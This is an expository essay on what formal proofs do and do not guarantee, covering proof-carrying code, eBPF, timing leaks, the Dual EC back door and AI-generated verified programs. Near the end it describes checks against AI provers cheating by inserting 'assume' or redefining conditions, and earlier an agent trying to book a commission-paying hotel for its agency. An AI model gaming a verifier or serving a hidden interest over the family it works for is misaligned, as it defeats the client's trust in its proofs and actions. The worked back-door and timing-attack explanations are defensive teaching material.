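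A policy can cover more than memory. Appel and Felten show how to state several stricter rules in *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) by giving the idealized machine extra registers that no real machine has. To require that a program yield, or let other programs run, at least once every K instructions, they add a register that starts at K and drops by 1 with each instruction. Every call to the host resets it to K. When the register reaches 0, the idealized machine has no legal next instruction, so a program with a safety proof never reaches that point.

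The same device limits how many locks a program holds at once. A lock gives a program exclusive use of some resource, so a program that holds too many can bring others to a halt. One imaginary register counts the locks, and the program may take another only if the count is below the limit. Appel and Felten use two registers to require that a program copy all its output to a log. One records everything the program has output and the other everything it has logged, each as a single enormous integer. The registers add no overhead when the program runs, since they exist only in the proof. Another policy lets a program send a network packet only if it has received an identical one.

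These rules exclude many harmful programs, but a program that does nothing but yield forever satisfies all of them. It takes no locks, has no output to log, and forwards no packets.

Richer policies are also easier to get wrong. Appel and Felten warn of this with an example that starts from Special J, a Java compiler by Necula, Lee and others that produces proof-carrying code. In its policy, whether an address is readable depends on the address alone. When a program calls malloc, a function that supplies more memory, one would expect new addresses to become readable. The policy instead treats any address that malloc returns as having been readable all along, although the program could not prove it before the call. The policy is consistent, and this oddity does no harm as it stands.

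Suppose a later designer adds two rules. A program may not call exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable, and the host guarantees that malloc can supply at least 100. The designer wants every program to call malloc at least once. But under this policy, any word that will be readable later is readable now, so a program that calls exit immediately can be proved safe.

This specification states the wrong condition, which even a perfect proof checker would not detect. Appel and Felten fix it by making readability depend on the machine's current state. More generally, they recommend defining every term of a policy in a well-understood logic and proving the policy's axioms as theorems. This rules out contradictory axioms, from which a supplier could prove any program safe. They also suggest writing simple working versions of functions such as malloc and proving that they satisfy the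 axioms, to check that the policy can be met. The rule about 30 words could still pass a check for contradictions, because it is consistent on a machine where the spare memory is readable from the start, so the designer would have to notice that this isn't the machine they had in mind.

### How far the defense goes

Proof-carrying code can be defended on the grounds that it is meant to guarantee only a minimum of safety, not useful programs, and this defense seems largely right. If ψ is the property of never writing outside the scratch area, then every filter that meets the packet-filter policy has ψ, no matter who wrote it or why. Even an adversarial prover that can choose any witness meeting the policy cannot choose one that writes outside the scratch area.

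The promise depends on the policy being sound. The Java policy in Necula's chapter had about 150 proof rules, and an error in one of them could let an unsafe program through. Appel and Felty (1999), in *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code*, reduce this risk by having the supplier prove the rules about data types from basic definitions, so the host no longer has to trust them.

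Packet filters also suit a policy of this kind because a filter decides only what its own application receives, so an author whose filter rejects everything has good reason to fix it. The kernel's designers can write a single policy for all filters, whereas a policy that guaranteed useful filters would have to specify which packets each application needs. The fit is imperfect because, for instance, the policy does not limit a filter's length, and a very long filter would slow the machine for everybody.

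The host bears the loss when it relies on what the code does. If the kernel uses a filter as its firewall, a memory-safe filter that accepts everything still leaves the whole machine exposed. The host therefore needs a postcondition about the result. For the IP filter, it could be "r0 means accept exactly when the packet's type field has the value for IP". The filter that rejects everything would fail this condition, because some packets are IP packets. But the host needs a different postcondition for each job, and for a real firewall someone has to decide which packets are dangerous before anyone can write the formula.

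### Descendants in Linux and in AI agents

The Berkeley Packet Filter has grown into eBPF, which lets programs extend the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. The kernel's built-in verifier analyzes each program before it runs and requires no proof from the supplier. The *eBPF Documentation* describes the verifier as a safety tool, "not a security tool inspecting what the programs are doing". By default, only privileged processes can load eBPF programs, so Linux relies on trust in the person loading the program where the verifier does not check.

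*KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack that abuses that trust. An eBPF program that passes the verifier intercepts the results of file reads and feeds false instructions to the software that manages containers, which are isolated groups of programs. The software then gives the attacker's container administrator privileges. KrakenGuard examines every path through an eBPF program and enforces additional rules about which kernel functions it calls, which parts of a packet it changes and what values it returns. The analysis commonly takes less than 30 seconds. These rules narrow the witness set considerably, but a load balancer could obey them and still balance the load badly. *VEP* (2025) comes closer to checking function, with a toolchain that lets programmers annotate eBPF programs and verify that they are correct.

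Two recent proposals would again have the kernel check proofs from the code's supplier. The eBPF verifier rejects many safe programs because its analysis is imprecise. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed that when the verifier cannot show that a program is safe, it should send the unproved condition to a solver outside the kernel and check the proof that comes back. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while a solver has more than 500,000. With the checker's help, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes an early prototype closer to Necula and Lee's design, in which the supplier's software does all the searching for proofs. Fink calls defining the safety policy a central design problem, partly because the policy has to keep up with changes to the kernel.

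Other researchers have applied the idea to AI agents that shop, book or pay on someone's behalf. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that agents attach short cryptographic certificates to their actions. A verifier can check these certificates without seeing the private data behind them. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi instead use a program called the Airlock, which carries out each action only if the agent supplies a formal proof that the action complies with an agreed contract.

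In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The contract also covers function, because the agency receives its 300-euro fee only when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. The model then rates the hotel 5.

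Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair a contract with the wrong terms. If the hotel had scored 7, this contract would also have let the agent book it for the commission, even with a better and cheaper hotel next door. To prevent this, the family would need a clause that compares each booking with the alternatives, and would have to specify which alternatives count.

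## Secrecy and timing, which a proof of correct output does not cover

The Airlock can enforce a rule such as "send the passport only to the consulate" by inspecting one action at a time. But some leaks don't show up in any single action, or even in a full record of one run.

Suppose a program checks a password of eight lowercase letters by comparing the guess with it from left to right and stopping at the first mismatch. Its answer is always right, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters match. An attacker who can time it precisely can try every first letter, keep the one that takes longest, and go on to the second. This takes at most 208 guesses, although there are about 209 billion possible passwords. Finding the leak requires comparing runs, because a check that takes three microseconds is harmless if every check takes three microseconds.

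### Conditions on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a run by its trace, the sequence of states that the system passes through, and a system by the set of all its traces. A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or fails on its own, such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file". A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces. For example, "the average response time over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty because it can't be checked one run at a time.

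Secrecy is a hyperproperty. One version of it, observational determinism, requires that runs with the same public inputs look the same to an observer. In a slightly simplified form of the formula that Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, give for it,

for all runs π and π′, if I(π) = I(π′) then O(π) = O(π′),

where I stands for the inputs that the observer can see and O for the outputs. The formula doesn't mention the secret, which may differ between π and π′.

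Clarkson and Schneider discuss checking such conditions with ordinary tools by joining the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. The proof then shows that if the public variables of the two copies agree at the start, they agree at the end, which is a trace property of the doubled program. Some policies need more copies. If a system splits a secret into k shares and must never give out all of them, a breach may show only after k runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough whenever each violation can be exposed by some set of at most k partial runs.

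### How a correct implementation loses a secret

Refinement is the step from a specification to an implementation that meets it. In the usual sense, an implementation refines a specification if the specification permits everything the implementation does. Consider this pair:

```
specification:     output any bit
implementation:    output the secret bit
```

Each run of the implementation outputs 0 or 1, as the specification requires, so the refinement is correct. Under the specification, an observer who sees a 1 can't infer the secret, because a 1 is possible whatever the secret is. But the implementation outputs the secret itself. Computer scientists call this loss of secrecy in a correct implementation the refinement paradox.

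The reason is that refinement removes traces. Trace properties survive this, because a property that every trace in a set has is also one that every trace in a subset has. But "output any bit" keeps the secret only because both outputs are possible for each value of the secret, and removing traces can change that. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that hold for every subset of a set of traces whenever they hold for the set itself. Observational determinism is one of them, because if all pairs of traces in a set agree, so do all pairs in any subset. But "output any bit" was not observationally deterministic even before refinement, since two of its traces can have the same public inputs and different outputs.

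In the toy case of numbers divisible by 5, the prover set the two free binary digits once. A program can make its free choice again in every run and use it to send out data that did not exist when the prover wrote the proof.

### A malicious developer with a valid proof

In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) imagine a developer who tries to "trap a system while delivering a mechanically checked proof of compliance". They work through examples in Coq and in the B method, which develops programs by explicit refinement.

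In one example, a login manager has an operation that lists the existing accounts. The specification requires the list to contain each account exactly once, in any order. The malicious developer's version compares the administrator's password with a value the developer controls. If the password is smaller, it lists the accounts in ascending order, and otherwise in descending order. Both orders satisfy the specification. Each call lets the developer halve the range in which the password lies, so 20 calls are enough to pick out one password from a million, even if the password never leaves protected memory.

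A second trick uses extra state. An implementation may add variables and store its data in a different form from the specification, provided that the results still match. Jaeger and Hardin specify an operation that returns true or false, with no further requirement. Their devious implementation adds a variable that initially holds a private key. Each call returns true or false according to the variable's last binary digit and then removes that digit, so repeated calls reveal the whole key. The specification doesn't mention the variable, so the developer has nothing to prove about it. In Coq, they get a similar effect by representing false by any even number and true by any odd one. The specification's notion of equality depends only on whether a number is even or odd, so the rest of the number can carry information.

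These programs are deliberately simple, and a code reviewer would probably notice the trick. But the refinement check accepts them, and Jaeger and Hardin warn that real Trojan horses are hard to detect.

Jaeger and Hardin explain that refinement is extensional, meaning that it compares only the inputs and outputs of programs. They therefore think the word "paradox" may be an overstatement. Refinement preserves what a specification requires of the results, whereas confidentiality restricts how a program arrives at them. This seems right, so a client who wants confidentiality has to ask for it separately.

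It is hard to write a specification that prevents leaks. The client could demand that the list of accounts always be in ascending order, but Jaeger and Hardin consider it impractical to remove every such freedom from a specification. They also try requiring the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts, so that its order cannot depend on the password. The developer then returns the right list after 10 units of time if the password is below the chosen value and 20 otherwise, so the timing leaks information about the password even though the output no longer does.

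### Constant time

Exact running times depend on the processor, its caches and whatever else the machine is doing. Cryptographers therefore use a stricter but more tractable condition called constant time. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, define it through a leakage trace, a list of events that builds up as the program runs. An event goes on the list whenever the program

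- reads from a memory address,
- writes to a memory address, or
- decides which way to go at a branch.

The trace contains the addresses but not the values stored there. Addresses affect timing because a processor fetches recently used data faster, and branches affect it because they determine which instructions run. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have identical leakage traces. Its running time may still vary with public inputs, such as the length of a message when that length is public.

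The password check that stops early fails this test, because its trace gets longer with each matching letter. Conoly and colleagues verify a comparison that passes. In simplified notation, for two arrays of n bytes that start at addresses x and y:

```
r := 0
while n ≠ 0:
    r := r OR (mem(x) XOR mem(y))
    x := x + 1;  y := y + 1;  n := n − 1
return (r = 0)
```

XOR gives 0 when two bytes are equal, and OR keeps any difference in r. The loop always runs to the end of both arrays, so its trace depends only on x, y and n.

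### One prediction for every passphrase

Suppose that a program takes a username u, which may leak, and a passphrase s, which may not. Write leak(u,s) for its leakage trace. Conoly and colleagues' requirement amounts to

∃f ∀u ∀s: leak(u,s) = f(u).

The function f predicts the trace from the username alone. Since one and the same f has to be right for every passphrase, the trace cannot depend on the passphrase. Now move one quantifier:

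∀s ∃f ∀u: leak(u,s) = f(u).

This version allows a different f for each passphrase. A program whose trace spells out the passphrase satisfies it, because for each s we can take the f that ignores u and returns s. Every deterministic program satisfies it, so a client who made this mistake would get a correct proof that guarantees nothing.

With the quantifiers in the right order, the prover can compare each run with f's prediction instead of reasoning about two runs side by side, because any two runs that match the same prediction match each other. The client can also permit a limited leak by giving f more information. A login program has to reveal whether the attempt was correct, so Conoly and colleagues let f depend on the username and on whether the attempt equals the password.

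The refinement paradox arises again when the program needs temporary memory. The source code doesn't specify the address of that memory, so the compiler could in principle choose one that encodes a secret. Conoly and colleagues allow the choice to depend only on what the program has already leaked. They found this rule hard to formalize. Their first attempt accidentally guaranteed that two allocations in a row would get the same address. Another definition, which they call reasonable at first sight, would have accepted a loop that runs a secret number of times.

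They then proved in Coq that the compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, preserves such guarantees down to machine code for RISC-V processors. For the comparison above, the machine code's trace depends on the two addresses, the length, and the locations of the code, the stack and the return point, but not on the contents of the arrays. They similarly proved that the trace of a password prompt, which checks whether each typed character ends the line, reveals only the length of the input. If a compiler replaced that check with a lookup in a 256-entry table, the output would stay the same, but the trace would reveal every character.

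The whole project took about a year. One person adapted the compiler proof, working 18 hours a week for 38 weeks. After that, a newly added compiler phase took only about five hours, and proving a program constant-time took roughly a tenth of the effort of proving its memory safety and defined behavior.

### Compilers that undo constant-time code

Most cryptographic software is compiled with general-purpose compilers such as GCC and LLVM, which have no such proof. They are designed to produce fast code with the right output, without regard to secrecy.

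Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured the effect on eight widely used cryptographic libraries whose developers aim for constant time. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures with more than 20 versions of GCC and LLVM at up to seven optimization levels. They ran each cryptographic function in an emulator with different secret keys and everything else fixed, including the random numbers, and compared the traces. They filtered out leaks already present in the source code as far as they could, because they were looking for those the compiler had introduced.

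They planned 44,604 such experiments and completed about 85% of them. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose source code has been formally proven free of such leaks.

The problem in HACL\* came from a standard trick for choosing between two values x and y without a branch. The program turns the secret condition into a mask, a number whose binary digits are all 1 or all 0, and computes

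(y AND mask) OR (x AND NOT mask).

Some versions of LLVM recognized this as a choice between x and y and replaced it with a branch on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors. For two other architectures, they computed the address of the chosen value and read from that address. The result is the same number, but the leakage trace now depends on the secret. HACL\*'s proof applied only to the source code, so it did not cover this change.

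Newer compilers caused more problems than older ones, which Schneider and colleagues attribute to more aggressive optimization. Less common processors fared worse than mainstream ones. Turning optimization off helped but did not remove every leak. The percentages cover many combinations of compiler, setting and processor that few people use, so they don't measure how much deployed software is at risk. The study also did not test whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But it compared only eight runs per experiment, so it may have missed leaks that appear rarely.

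*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* similarly reports that source code that looks safe only sometimes compiles to a safe program. Its tests supported the claims made for two libraries, BearSSL and libsodium, although Schneider and colleagues had found leaks in both under some combinations. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) looked for the optimization steps that cause such leaks and for compiler options that switch them off, so that developers need not modify the compiler.

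Checking the compiled program directly avoids the compiler problem, but the checking tools can introduce errors too. One approach is to translate the machine code back into a higher-level language and analyze that. *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) shows that current decompilers can remove a leak during the translation, so the analysis accepts a program that leaks.

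### Proving secrecy, and for which machine

One reply is that secrecy is a property like any other, so a client who wants it should put it in the specification. Conoly and colleagues' results support this, and so does work on operating systems. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of correctness, proved that it has no storage channels, which are leaks through state the kernel manages. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains that they avoided the refinement paradox by leaving no observable choice open in the specification.

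Refinement can preserve security without fixing every observable choice. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, add a condition to refinement. A step of the implementation may reveal something only if the matching step of the specification does, and the security policy must treat both steps alike. They applied the method to the message system in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that keep programs apart, and found that two leaks known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore version. In their simplified example of such a leak, program A may send messages to B, but B may not send anything to A. If A gets an error whenever B's message queue is full, B can signal to A by emptying the queue or leaving it full. Sun and colleagues proved a revised design secure in a model that leaves out timing, and they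 report that the proofs took little more effort than ordinary refinement.

Any proof about timing also depends on a model of the hardware. Necula and Lee could leave caches and timing out of their idealized processor, but here they are the main concern. Conoly and colleagues' theorem covers machine code, not a physical processor. Modern processors predict the outcome of a branch and start executing instructions before that outcome has been computed. Spectre attacks can exploit this to extract secrets, even from programs that are constant-time in the sense above.

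Buckley and colleagues aim to prove that seL4 can prevent leaks between programs through caches and similar hardware. They can't predict the exact sequence of memory accesses, because manufacturers leave those details open. They therefore reason about the set of all addresses that a program might touch, and require the guarantee to hold for every sequence of accesses within that set. The hardware must also reset its internal state whenever the kernel switches between programs that must stay apart. Mainstream x86 and Arm processors had no complete way to do this, so the researchers used a RISC-V processor to which team member Nils Wistoff and others had added a suitable instruction. Buckley and colleagues proved that any system meeting their requirements is free of such leaks, but they had not finished connecting this result to seL4's existing proofs, which run to more than a million lines.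 The work also assumes a single processor core and programs that do not communicate at all.

Ganz, Knothe and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSBee*, show how much the verdict can depend on the hardware model. They modified CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, to remove branches that depend on secrets by computing both alternatives and keeping the right one. Their test case was the decryption routine of an electronic door opener, in which one subroutine returned early whenever a secret-dependent number was zero. A timing analyzer then calculated the shortest and longest possible running times of the routine under several models of the processor, in thousands of cycles:

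| Model of the processor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every instruction takes one cycle | 64.1 to 105.6 | 200.1 |
| With an instruction cache | 56.9 to 84.0 | 144.5 to 148.7 |
| With a data cache | 142.7 to 335.5 | 452.0 to 556.1 |
| Multiplication time varies | 18.9 to 38.5 | 63.8 to 69.6 |

The new program is exactly constant-time under only the first of the four models, and it is considerably slower than the old one under all four. On the real processor, statistical tests still found timing differences between secret inputs. Ganz and colleagues removed these by rewriting the table lookups so that each one accesses every part of the table. The running time still varied from run to run, but their tests no longer found a link between the variation and the secret.

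## Cryptographic constants that met the standard and could hide a trapdoor

A supplier can sometimes hide a harmful property so well that no practical examination of the object would reveal it. A timing leak is easier to test for, by running a program with different secrets and comparing how long each run takes. A clear real example of a property that can be hidden this well is the trapdoor, or back door, that may exist in Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2006. Whoever chose its two constants, P and Q, could have kept a secret number that makes the output predictable.

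Encryption needs many random numbers. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and a generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. Some of these are public, such as the values two computers exchange at the start of a secure connection, and others become secret keys. An attacker who sees the public ones must not be able to work out the rest.

### How the back door works

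P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + ax + b,

where x and y are whole numbers below some prime p, and the two sides only have to leave the same remainder when divided by p. A rule for adding points turns any two of them into a third (one extra point serves as zero), and sP means s copies of P added together. Computing sP from s and P is fast, but recovering s from P and sP is extremely slow. On the 256-bit curve that Dual EC normally uses, the best general method in the public literature takes about 3 × 10³⁸ additions.

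The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. Each round does two things:

output = x(sQ),  next state = x(sP),

where x(…) is the first coordinate of a point. Suppose an attacker knows a number d with P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the attack goes. The attacker sees the output and uses the curve's equation to find the second coordinate, which gives the point R = sQ. Multiplying by d gives

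dR = d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

and the first coordinate of sP is the next state. The attacker never learns s, but can now compute every later output.

The attack can be worked by hand on the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 with p = 17. Let Q = (5, 1) and d = 4, so that P = 4Q = (3, 1). If the state is 2, the output is 6, the first coordinate of 2Q = (6, 3), and the next state is 13, the first coordinate of 2P = (13, 7). An attacker who sees the 6 substitutes it for x in the equation and finds that y is 3 or 14. Either value works because the two points are mirror images, and multiplying both by the same number gives the same first coordinate. Multiplying (6, 3) by d gives (13, 7), so the attacker knows that the state is now 13 and the next output will be 16, the first coordinate of 13Q.

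The real generator drops the top 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try 65,536 possibilities. About half of them correspond to points on the curve, and a little more output shows which of these is correct. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson tested the attack with a Q of their own. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they report that 32 bytes of output identified the state every time.

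### Why checking the points does not help

A checker can confirm that P and Q are on the curve by putting their coordinates into the equation. In the small example, any two of the 18 nonzero points pass. Every pair also has a d, because the curve has 19 points including zero, and since 19 is prime, every nonzero point is a multiple of every other. Shumow and Ferguson point out that the same holds for NIST's curves. A client therefore can't require in the specification that no such d exist, since no pair would meet that requirement.

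Security depends on whether anyone knows d. A dishonest designer can pick d first and quickly compute P = dQ, but finding d from P and Q alone is slow. An honest designer who picks two points at random might publish the same pair. Whether anyone knows d is therefore an unusual side property, because it depends on how the witness was produced as well as on what the witness is.

That problem may be easier than cryptographers thought. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) reported that elliptic curves are affected. Anyone who computed Dual EC's d could use the back door, but they might still not learn whether the designer had known d, since d exists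 either way.

### From standard to withdrawal

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied Dual EC and its points. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. In his reply, which Bernstein and colleagues reprint, Johnson said that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". A private key of this kind opens the back door. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q more openly and did not allow him to discuss that idea in public.

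Two Certicom employees, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, described the back door in a patent application in January 2005. According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported it that year to the committee writing a parallel American standard. NIST published its standard in June 2006 anyway. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and only products that used the NSA's points could obtain official certification.

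Shumow and Ferguson made the warning public at a conference in August 2007. They said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had d. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the warning to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator.

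In September 2013 several newspapers reported on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The New York Times wrote that the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. In December Reuters reported that the agency had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its software library. NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance in April 2014 (Nextgov, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, 2014). It published the final revision in 2015, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015), in a NIST bulletin, attributed the revision to public concern about the generator's security.

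Nobody has published d or shown that the NSA kept it. The case for intent rests on the leaked documents and on how well the events fit together. For example, the 2006 standard let software mix extra input into the state, which often defeated the back door. A change in March 2007 made the back door work again. The change was officially meant to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, though Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler fix that would have done this better. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) suggests that the NSA noticed the problem and persuaded NIST to make the change, but labels this a theory.

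Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a different account in May 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. This account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA. In April 2014, Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others had posted a practical test of the attack with their own parameters, although George said a month later that no critic had done this. They replaced P and Q in four software libraries with points whose d they knew and attacked encrypted web connections. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the state took under three seconds for one version of RSA's library, about an hour for another, and up to three hours for Microsoft's library.

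### Constants with nothing up the sleeve

The usual remedy is to derive constants by a public procedure that leaves the designer no room to choose. Cryptographers call the results "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". A typical procedure puts the digits of a familiar constant such as π through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can control or work backward from.

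This would have worked for Dual EC. Brown and Vanstone's patent application proposed hashing some text to get the first coordinate of Q. Even after trying a million texts, the designer would not know d for any of the resulting points. P would have to be fixed beforehand or also derived by hashing, because otherwise the designer could derive Q by hashing, choose d, and set P = dQ.

Trying many inputs helps a designer who can recognize a bad constant. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) study this threat when the constant is the curve itself. They imagine a designer who secretly knows of a weakness in a small fraction of the curves that pass all public tests. The researchers know of no such weakness, so as a harmless stand-in they count a curve as weak if one of its coefficients contains the text BADA55 when written in base 16, which uses the letters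 A to F as digits.

Some standards publish a "seed" and compute a coefficient by hashing it, but the designer can keep trying seeds until one gives a suitable coefficient. Bernstein and colleagues wanted a 256-bit curve whose coefficient begins with BADA55EC, which happens once in 2³² curves. They also required it to meet strict security tests that only about one curve in 2¹⁵ passes, so roughly one seed in 140 trillion would work. A cluster of 41 graphics processors found one within seven hours.

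Brainpool, a German consortium that distrusted unexplained seeds, used the digits of π and e instead. But someone still has to write the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues counted plausible ways of doing so:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Starting constant: π, e, cos(1) or 14 others, or a reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Which of its binary digits to use, and how to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
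| Size and position of the counter that produces further candidates | 9 |
| Length of the hash input and order of its bytes | 12 |
| How to obtain the curve's two coefficients from the input | 8 |

These choices combine into about a million procedures (2²⁰), each of which outputs a curve. BADA55 appears in a given coefficient about once in 136,000 curves, so several of the procedures produce it. The researchers published one that starts from cos(1), with a respectable-sounding reason for every step. They also published one that starts from e and produces the same text, as evidence that they had chosen the text in advance.

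The designer can drop the hash function and take the smallest numbers that work. That still leaves the security level, the size and shape of the prime, the form of the equation and several other things to settle, for a total of 294,912 combinations. Insisting on the fastest secure curve is much stricter and leaves fewer than 960. If N curves are available and a fraction ε of them are weak, the chance that at least one is weak is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, as *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) notes, provided that the weaknesses are independent. For a weakness that affects one curve in 100,000, this gives:

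| Official reason for the curve | Curves available | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|---|
| It is the fastest | under 960 | under 1% |
| It has the smallest numbers | 294,912 | 95% |
| It comes from a natural constant | about a million | over 99.99% |

The counts depend on what the public would accept, which Bernstein and colleagues had to judge. A suspicious committee might reject some options, but the total comes from multiplying many small choices, so it would stay large even if the committee ruled out half the hash functions. The researchers do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a standard in this way, and if every curve that passes the public tests is sound, choosing among them does no harm. They also know of no proposal that narrows the choice to a single curve.

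A public procedure protects users only if somebody runs it. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's and found that it produced the published Brainpool curves only at the largest size. They found no earlier mention of the discrepancy, although the standard was about ten years old. A later Brainpool document contains a working procedure.

NIST's curves came with seeds that the NSA supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) traced them to an ordinary random-number routine started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reimplemented the method to verify the result and paid a bounty for it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The clock times fall in 1997 and 1998. The finding makes it much less likely that the NSA searched for special seeds, but does not rule it out, because two years contain about 63 million seconds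 and a designer could have tried many of them. The method also yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA left out.

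## Programs written and proved by AI against a formal specification

The designer of Dual EC chose two constants. Writing a program involves far more choices, and an AI system can now make nearly all of them. The client supplies a formal specification, and the system returns a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it.

### From specification to accepted program

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a system of this kind. It works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In a Dafny specification, "requires" marks a precondition on the inputs and "ensures" marks a postcondition on the result. Their example adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n. In simplified notation:

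```
method Sum(n) returns (total)
  requires n ≥ 0
  ensures  total = n(n+1)/2
{
  total := 0;  k := 0
  while k < n
    invariant k ≤ n
    invariant total = k(k+1)/2
  { k := k + 1;  total := total + k }
}
```

The client writes the first three lines and the AI system writes the rest. The verifier must prove that both invariants hold before the loop starts and that each pass through the loop preserves them. The loop stops when k reaches n, and the second invariant then becomes the postcondition. The invariants have no effect when the program runs.

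AxDafny repeats the following steps up to 20 times:

1. A language model proposes code and annotations.
2. Simple checks confirm that the client's conditions are still in the file, and that the file contains no command such as "assume", which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof.
3. Dafny tries to verify the program and reports which statements it could not prove, and where.
4. A second language model looks for subtler cheating, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.
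5. If any check fails, the first model receives the error messages and a summary of lessons from earlier attempts, and tries again.

On 250 competition problems, a single attempt by GPT-5.5 succeeded 11.6% of the time, while AxDafny succeeded 56.4% of the time.

In Lean, the AI system has to write out the proof itself, and the difficulty of the proof depends on how the program works. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a list. One program compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and an induction on the list proves it correct almost directly. A shorter program goes through the list and keeps a running maximum, but its proof needs an extra lemma about what happens from any starting value. Li and colleagues' system therefore sketches several programs with their proofs and, among those that follow the client's instructions, picks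 the one whose proof looks easiest. This raised success rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods. Ease of proof therefore influences which program the client gets. Li and colleagues note that a search that looks at every item in a sorted list is much easier to verify than a binary search, but much slower.

The underlying idea is older than language models. *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980), by Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger, treats writing a program as a theorem-proving task. The system tries to prove that a suitable output exists for every input and builds the program as the proof proceeds, so the program takes its structure from the proof, as Kreitz's square root programs do. Edsger Dijkstra had argued in 1976 that programmers should develop a program and its proof "hand in hand", and Li and colleagues based their approach on his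 argument. Unlike a deductive system, which reaches its program by valid steps, a language model can guess, because the checker rejects bad guesses.

### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose that a client wants a program that sorts lists, and writes only that the output must be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j].

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The client could add that the output must be as long as the input, but then the program can return a list of zeros. If the client also requires every input value to appear in the output, the program can still turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2]. The client needs to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, so that the output is a rearrangement of the input.

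These two conditions completely determine the output for whole numbers, but they may not for records. If the client sorts Ana (30), Ben (25) and Cal (30) by age, Ben comes first, but Ana and Cal can follow in either order. Many users expect a stable sort, which keeps tied records in their original order, but the specification doesn't require one. Ten tied records have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a program could use their order to pass on 21 bits of information, much as Jaeger and Hardin's login manager did with its list of accounts.

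The specification also leaves speed open. A program that tries rearrangements of the list until it finds one in ascending order is quite easy to prove correct. But a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, and going through them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. Merge sort needs at most 69 comparisons for the same list. A proved program may also use a great deal of memory, and its running time may depend on the values it sorts, which matters if they are secret.

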